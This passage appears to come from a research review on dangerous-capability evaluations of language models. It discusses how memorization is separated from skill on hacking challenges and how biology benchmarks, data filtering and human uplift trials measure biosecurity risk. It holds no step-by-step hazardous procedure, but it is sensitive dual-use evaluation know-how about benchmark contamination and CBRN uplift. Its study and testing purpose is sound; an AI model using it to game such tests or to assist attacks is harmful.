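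The estimates are probably far too low. They are in the hundreds for every model, even those with billions of parameters. If they were accurate, a coefficient of 500 and a billion data points would make the main term in a model's description length about 15,000 bits, or two kilobytes. Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic. They couldn't use the theoretical setting for β because it made the sampling unstable, so they set nβ to 30 for every model. They therefore interpret changes within one model, measured with the same settings, rather than the absolute values.

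### How much a model can memorize

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage more directly by training small models on random text. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. Because there was no rule to learn, a trained model could predict a string better than chance only if it had stored part of it.

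The amount a model stored rose with the amount of training text and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits weren't used to store memorized text.

Other experiments have given different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a capacity of about 0.8 bits when models had to memorize random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits for each weight added in fine-tuning a Qwen model. Capacity therefore seems to depend on what the model stores and how it is trained, and 3.6 bits isn't a universal constant.

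Real text has patterns as well as details, so Morris and colleagues separate the two with a reference model trained on much more text. For a text x, the number of memorized bits is

log₂ [ max(p_model(x), p_ref(x)) / p_ref(x) ],

where p_model and p_ref are the probabilities that the two models give to the text. Suppose a CTF flag has 16 random hexadecimal digits, which is 64 bits of information. If the reference model can only guess and the tested model gives the flag a probability of ½, the tested model has memorized 63 bits of it. If both models can work out a sum, they give the answer about the same probability, and the number of memorized bits is close to zero.

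When trained on small amounts of text, the models mostly memorized it. They began to generalize only when the text contained more information than they could store. With enough text and no duplicates, they reproduced passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen, so the predictability of the passages explained all the successful extractions.

These results also help explain why membership inference does so poorly. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the success of the loss threshold from a model's capacity and the size of its training set. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on three different amounts of text, the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and the actual scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For modern models, which train on at least 100 tokens per parameter, it predicts a score of 0.5, no better than guessing.

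That prediction is for an average text that appears once. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens could store an average of about 0.002 bits per token, but models don't spread their capacity evenly. They can memorize a popular write-up in full and almost nothing of an obscure web page.

### Does compression imply generalization?

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a prequential code, which avoids describing the network's weights. The receiver knows the network's design and training procedure and already has the inputs, such as a set of pictures, so the sender transmits only the labels, in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same network on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode and decode the next block. By the end, the receiver has all the labels and can reproduce the trained network.

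The researchers' measure of complexity is the regret:

regret = bits to send the labels block by block − bits to encode them with the final network.

Suppose there are 1,000 pictures in ten equally common classes. An untrained network needs about 3.3 bits per label. If the network learns a rule from the first 100 pictures and then needs only 0.2 bits per label, the total is about 510 bits. A network that only memorizes gets no better at predicting the next label, so its total is about 3,320 bits. Even if both final networks fit all the labels perfectly, the regret is more than six times as high for the one that memorized.

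Yang and colleagues calculated the regret for 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Regret had a correlation of 0.92 with how much worse each network did on new pictures than on its training pictures. The best competing measure, which also uses the network's internal activity, had a correlation of 0.84 with the gap in loss and 0.72 with the gap in accuracy. Results were similar for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a harder set.

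They also prove that the average regret is at least as large as a certain description length of the trained weights, and derive a limit on test errors from this. The proof needs a condition that can fail when a network fits its training data badly. Three of the CIFAR-100 networks fit their data badly and had negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on any description length. The condition can also fail under strong memorization, when the weights almost completely determine the training labels. This second failure matters more for contamination, because the guarantee may not hold in the case an evaluator is trying to detect.

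The experiments covered only image classifiers, and Yang and colleagues leave language models to future work. The method also requires training the network on larger and larger parts of the data, which Yang and colleagues split into 40 blocks. A developer could do this for a small fine-tuning run, but could hardly do it for the full training of a frontier model.

### Why one number can't settle an evaluation

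Leaked test answers take up far too little of a large model's capacity to noticeably affect its overall complexity. If each of Cybench's 40 flags had 16 random hexadecimal digits, the flags would total 2,560 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits, more than ten million times as much. Memorizing every flag could therefore raise the Cybench score to 100 percent without visibly changing a complexity measure for the whole network.

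The local learning coefficient also depends on the data used to calculate the loss. An evaluator who measures it on general web text learns how the model fits that text, but little about hacking. The evaluator could use the hacking challenges instead, but the method assumes that the trained weights are close to a minimum of the loss. That may not be true for a small set of challenges, and the sampler could then easily find weights with a lower loss and give a negative estimate.

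Even a correct value of the coefficient would be hard to interpret, because large models both memorize and generalize. The coefficient rose during most of the Pythia models' training, when they were presumably learning useful patterns as well as storing text. A model that learns to exploit a new kind of software flaw also has to store more information. There is no known threshold between models that answer from memory and models that have the skill.

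A simpler function doesn't always have a lower coefficient either. Lau and colleagues constructed a model with a single weight w, between 0 and 1, that computes

w⁸ × (simple rule) + (1 − w⁸) × (random lookup table).

The coefficient is 1/2 at w = 1, where the model follows the rule, and 1/16 at w = 0, where it uses the table. Near 0, w⁸ is so small that many values of w give almost exactly the table, while near 1 a small change in w moves the model away from the rule. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and think the coefficient may be more meaningful in real networks. But the example shows that the coefficient measures how hard a function is for a particular network to represent, which isn't the same as how simple the function is.

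Morris and colleagues' measure of memorized bits is more useful to evaluators because they can calculate it for a single answer. However, it requires a suitable reference model, as the better membership attacks do. If the tested model is simply better at hacking than the reference model, it will give a correct exploit a higher probability, and the formula will count that skill as memorization.

Sampling the coefficient also requires the slope of the loss at many weight settings, which an outsider can't get from a service that returns only text or token probabilities. For someone who has the weights, the computation is manageable. One estimate for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters took about three and a half hours on a single high-end processor.

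### Comparing checkpoints

A developer could learn more from the coefficient by tracking it through training, using the same data and sampling settings each time. Urdshals and colleagues cite evidence that some algorithmic abilities emerge when the coefficient changes sharply, so a sharp change might help the developer find when a model learned something new.

For a hacking evaluation, the developer could save checkpoints before and after the model trains on CTF write-ups, then measure each checkpoint's score and coefficient on the challenges the write-ups cover and on new challenges of the same kind. If both measures jumped on the covered challenges but stayed flat on the new ones, the model probably memorized answers. If the score rose equally on both sets, the model probably gained a skill, regardless of how the coefficient changed.

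This comparison would rely mainly on the scores on new challenges. The coefficient might show which checkpoints to examine more closely, particularly where the score moves in small steps because there are only 40 challenges. Nobody appears to have tried this on a dangerous-capability test. The theory behind the Pythia study also doesn't yet cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the stages in which developers turn a language model into an agent that can attack a server.

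## Biology tests, where recalled knowledge can itself be the danger

Most of the methods described so far separate recall from skill so that an evaluator can discount the recall. Discounting recall makes sense for a CTF flag, but less sense in biology, where a model can help someone cause harm just by recalling a fact they didn't know.

OpenAI's definition of a dangerous biological capability doesn't exclude recall. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) says that a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices enough extra help to create known biological threats. Creating a known threat requires no new science, so a model that remembers published research well might qualify.

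Researchers call this kind of help uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that in AI safety research, the term means an increase in human capability from access to AI. Researchers usually compare this with what the same people could do using only the internet.

### Recalled answers and recalled facts

| What the model recalls | Effect on the test score | Help to a user |
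|---|---|---|
| The answer to item 12 is C | Raises it on that item | None |
| The fact that item 12 asks about | Raises it, even if the evaluator rewords the item | Some, if the user couldn't easily find the fact |
| A published laboratory procedure | Raises it on questions about that procedure | Some, if the user can carry it out |
| A known software exploit | Raises it on challenges with that flaw | Access to systems that still have the flaw |

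The last row shows that the problem isn't limited to biology. A model that has memorized an exploit can help someone break into any system whose owner hasn't installed the fix, even if the model couldn't have found the flaw itself. The exploit becomes less useful as more owners install the fix, whereas biological knowledge tends to stay useful longer.

An evaluator can distinguish the first row from the second by shuffling the options or asking for the answer in words. New questions about other facts are less informative than new hacking challenges, because a hacking skill should carry over to a new challenge, but a model can know one fact and not another without having cheated.

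### Items that a model can guess

A model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly without using either recall or skill. WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing should score 25 percent. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent.

They then gave three models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 54.7 percent of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4 percent and OLMo 2 32B 50.1 percent. All three were right on 405 items, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing. The researchers removed those items, leaving 868.

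Leaked answers probably explain little of this. Llama 3.3 did best of the three, and the researchers had included it because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP was released.

Some of the 405 items are still useful, because if only one of the four options is a true statement, a model that knows the subject can pick it out without seeing the question. The remaining 868 items still contain some shortcuts, because an item stayed in the set if at least one of the three models got it wrong. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also used a version of the test that hides the options. They calculated the probability that a model gave to each possible answer separately, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. This worked for 1,076 of the questions.

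### Training with and without the hazardous documents

To find out how much the scores depend on hazardous text, O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch with and without it. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filters worked as follows:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from research papers on hazardous topics, which gave a list of 6,178 terms.
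2. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of them. This was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage.
3. The weak filter was the same in the main stage. In the final stage, a classifier reviewed the documents that the list had caught and put many of them back, so the filter removed only 5.0 percent.

The filtered models saw some of the remaining text more than once, so that the total amount of training was the same.

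| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all 1,273 items | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 guessable items | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 items | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Options hidden (1,076 items) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

On the 868 items, the filters lowered the score by about 9 points, nearly four times the standard error of the difference. With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. MMLU scores changed much less, so the filters didn't make the models worse at everything. Scores fell most on the guessable items, which suggests that those items also depended partly on knowledge of the subject.

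The filtered models might also have done worse because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions about biology. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the term list caught. Both models gained about 2 points on the 868 items, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

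This experiment is close to the ideal of training the same model twice, but it removed a whole subject rather than a set of test items. Some of the papers behind the term list were also sources for the WMDP-Bio questions. The filters would have removed those papers, most copies of the questions, and a lot of background biology. The experiment therefore shows that the scores depend on this material, but not whether the unfiltered model had memorized particular answers. Knowing that the scores depend on this material is more useful for judging the danger, because the knowledge could help a user whichever document it came from.

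Removing only part of the material may have little effect. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, an open model. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and was trained on the full amount of biology text. Comparing two different models gives weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but the result would make sense if the remaining half of the text still contained most of the facts.

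A model that hasn't memorized a piece of knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. An evaluator who tests such a model without a search tool could therefore understate the risk. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person could search for easily found information without the model's help. The danger from recall is probably greatest for knowledge that is scattered, obscure or hard for a novice to recognize as relevant.

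### Tests that go beyond published facts

To estimate the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained a version of it on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, among other data. WMDP could no longer measure that version's knowledge, so they needed other tests.

One was **TroubleshootingBench**, which OpenAI built from unpublished laboratory protocols:

1. Scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online. If a protocol was based on a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly.
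2. For each protocol, they wrote three questions. Each question introduced a mistake in one step and described how the experiment turned out, and the answer had to identify what had gone wrong.
3. The scientists submitted more than 100 protocols. After they had checked one another's work, OpenAI kept the best 52.
4. Twelve other scientists with PhDs answered one question per protocol, and the models answered the same 52 questions. OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of the human scores as its warning level.

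The questions focus on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually acquire by doing the work and rarely write down. In 2025, gpt-oss did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even after extra training for this purpose. However, the specially trained version beat OpenAI's expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats. This could be because the written questions depend more on recall, or simply because finding mistakes is harder.

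Unpublished protocols prevent a model from reciting the answer, but a model might still notice the mistake by comparing the protocol with a similar published one. The measurement is also rough, because a score of 50 percent on 52 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, and the 80th percentile of twelve people is roughly the score of the third best. The test could also understate the help a real user would get, because an attacker can choose a published protocol that the model knows well.

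The **Virology Capabilities Test** (VCT) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists VCT as a private test of dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, and WMDP as a public one.

The format makes guessing harder than on WMDP. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the model has to identify all the true ones. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 attempts with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. The human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

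*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8 percent, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1 percent. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of the experts on the same test.

The strict scoring makes this gap look larger than it would if each statement were scored separately. If every question had five statements and errors were independent, a score of 22.1 percent would mean judging about 74 percent of the statements correctly, and 43.8 percent would mean about 85 percent, which is still a clear lead for the model. The result doesn't show whether the model worked out its answers or remembered them from laboratory manuals and discussions, but either could help a user who lacks the experience.

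OpenAI's **Bio-Probe** uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, according to the company's description quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the results support the hypothesis. Using unpublished results largely rules out recall of the answer, but 21 results are too few for a precise score. OpenAI calls the test exploratory and uses it to study how models can help with research in general.

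Two experts in pandemic science tried to elicit ideas for new biological threats from a version of the same model without safeguards. They concluded that it struggled to combine known concepts into novel ones. This is reassuring about new threats but provides little evidence about known ones, for which recall may be enough.

### Trials with written answers and plans

Scores on these tests show what a model can do by itself. To measure uplift, researchers give some people access to a model, limit others to the internet, and compare how well the two groups do.

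Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared people working with and without models on eight sets of biology tasks that can be done at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with or without models. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results.

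A ratio can make a small gain look large. If novices without models got 5 percent of the answers right, a 4.16-fold improvement would mean that novices with models got only about 21 percent right. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

Trials based on test questions can also be contaminated. If a model recalls that the answer to item 12 is C and a novice copies it, the correct answer counts as uplift, although the novice has gained nothing useful outside the test. Most of the tests in this trial were private, but LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam were public, and some participants found the questions online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and, for LAB-Bench, asked participants not to look at the answers.

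Written attack plans are closer to the real concern because there is no answer key to leak. For Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led by researchers at Amazon, people without expert knowledge planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks in simulated scenarios. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped with. The participants were in three groups:

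| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wrote a plan without the model | Revised it with the model |
| B | Wrote a plan without the model | Did not take part |
| C | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

Comparing group C with the first-day plans of groups A and B shows whether the model helps people write a plan from scratch. Comparing group A's two versions shows whether it helps them improve an existing plan. The second comparison is weaker because no group revised its plans without the model, and people might improve a plan anyway given another day.

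Gupta and colleagues tested whether the model made people's plans materially better than internet access did, and confirmed this uplift only for radiological attacks. In the other areas, including biology, the model still sometimes gave instructions that graders considered as good as an expert's. A model can therefore recall expert-level material without providing much uplift.

### Trials in the laboratory

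A good plan is useful only to someone who can carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). They worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that represented the main steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

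| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but so few people completed the core tasks that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Together, these results suggest a modest benefit.

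Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions from the models for growing cells, a standard procedure. They had more trouble with a cloning task in which the model had to analyse particular DNA sequences and recommend materials, and the models often got these wrong. This may be because recall was enough for the standard procedure, while the cloning task required the model to reason about unfamiliar material.

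A later analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), supports the view that bad advice was part of the problem. In the original trial, 56 people in the group with models requested the right DNA fragments for the cloning task, and 12 of them completed it. The later analysis found that only 29 of the 56 had used both the right fragments and a suitable method in their last attempt. Many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. The success rate at the hands-on step could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41 percent, instead of the 12 out of 56, or 21 percent, that had made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. The 41 percent may be too high for novices in general, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

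Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. Their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, think people rely too much on inexperience as a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They base this judgement on their own laboratory experience, not on a measurement of what novices can do.

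Trials like these don't need to separate memory from skill, because they measure how much the model helps people, regardless of how it produced that help. But they are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends new trials every six months to check whether benchmark scores still predict real uplift. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect outside the laboratory. Participants in the 2025 trial had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker might lack, but they had only eight weeks, and an attacker might take much longer.
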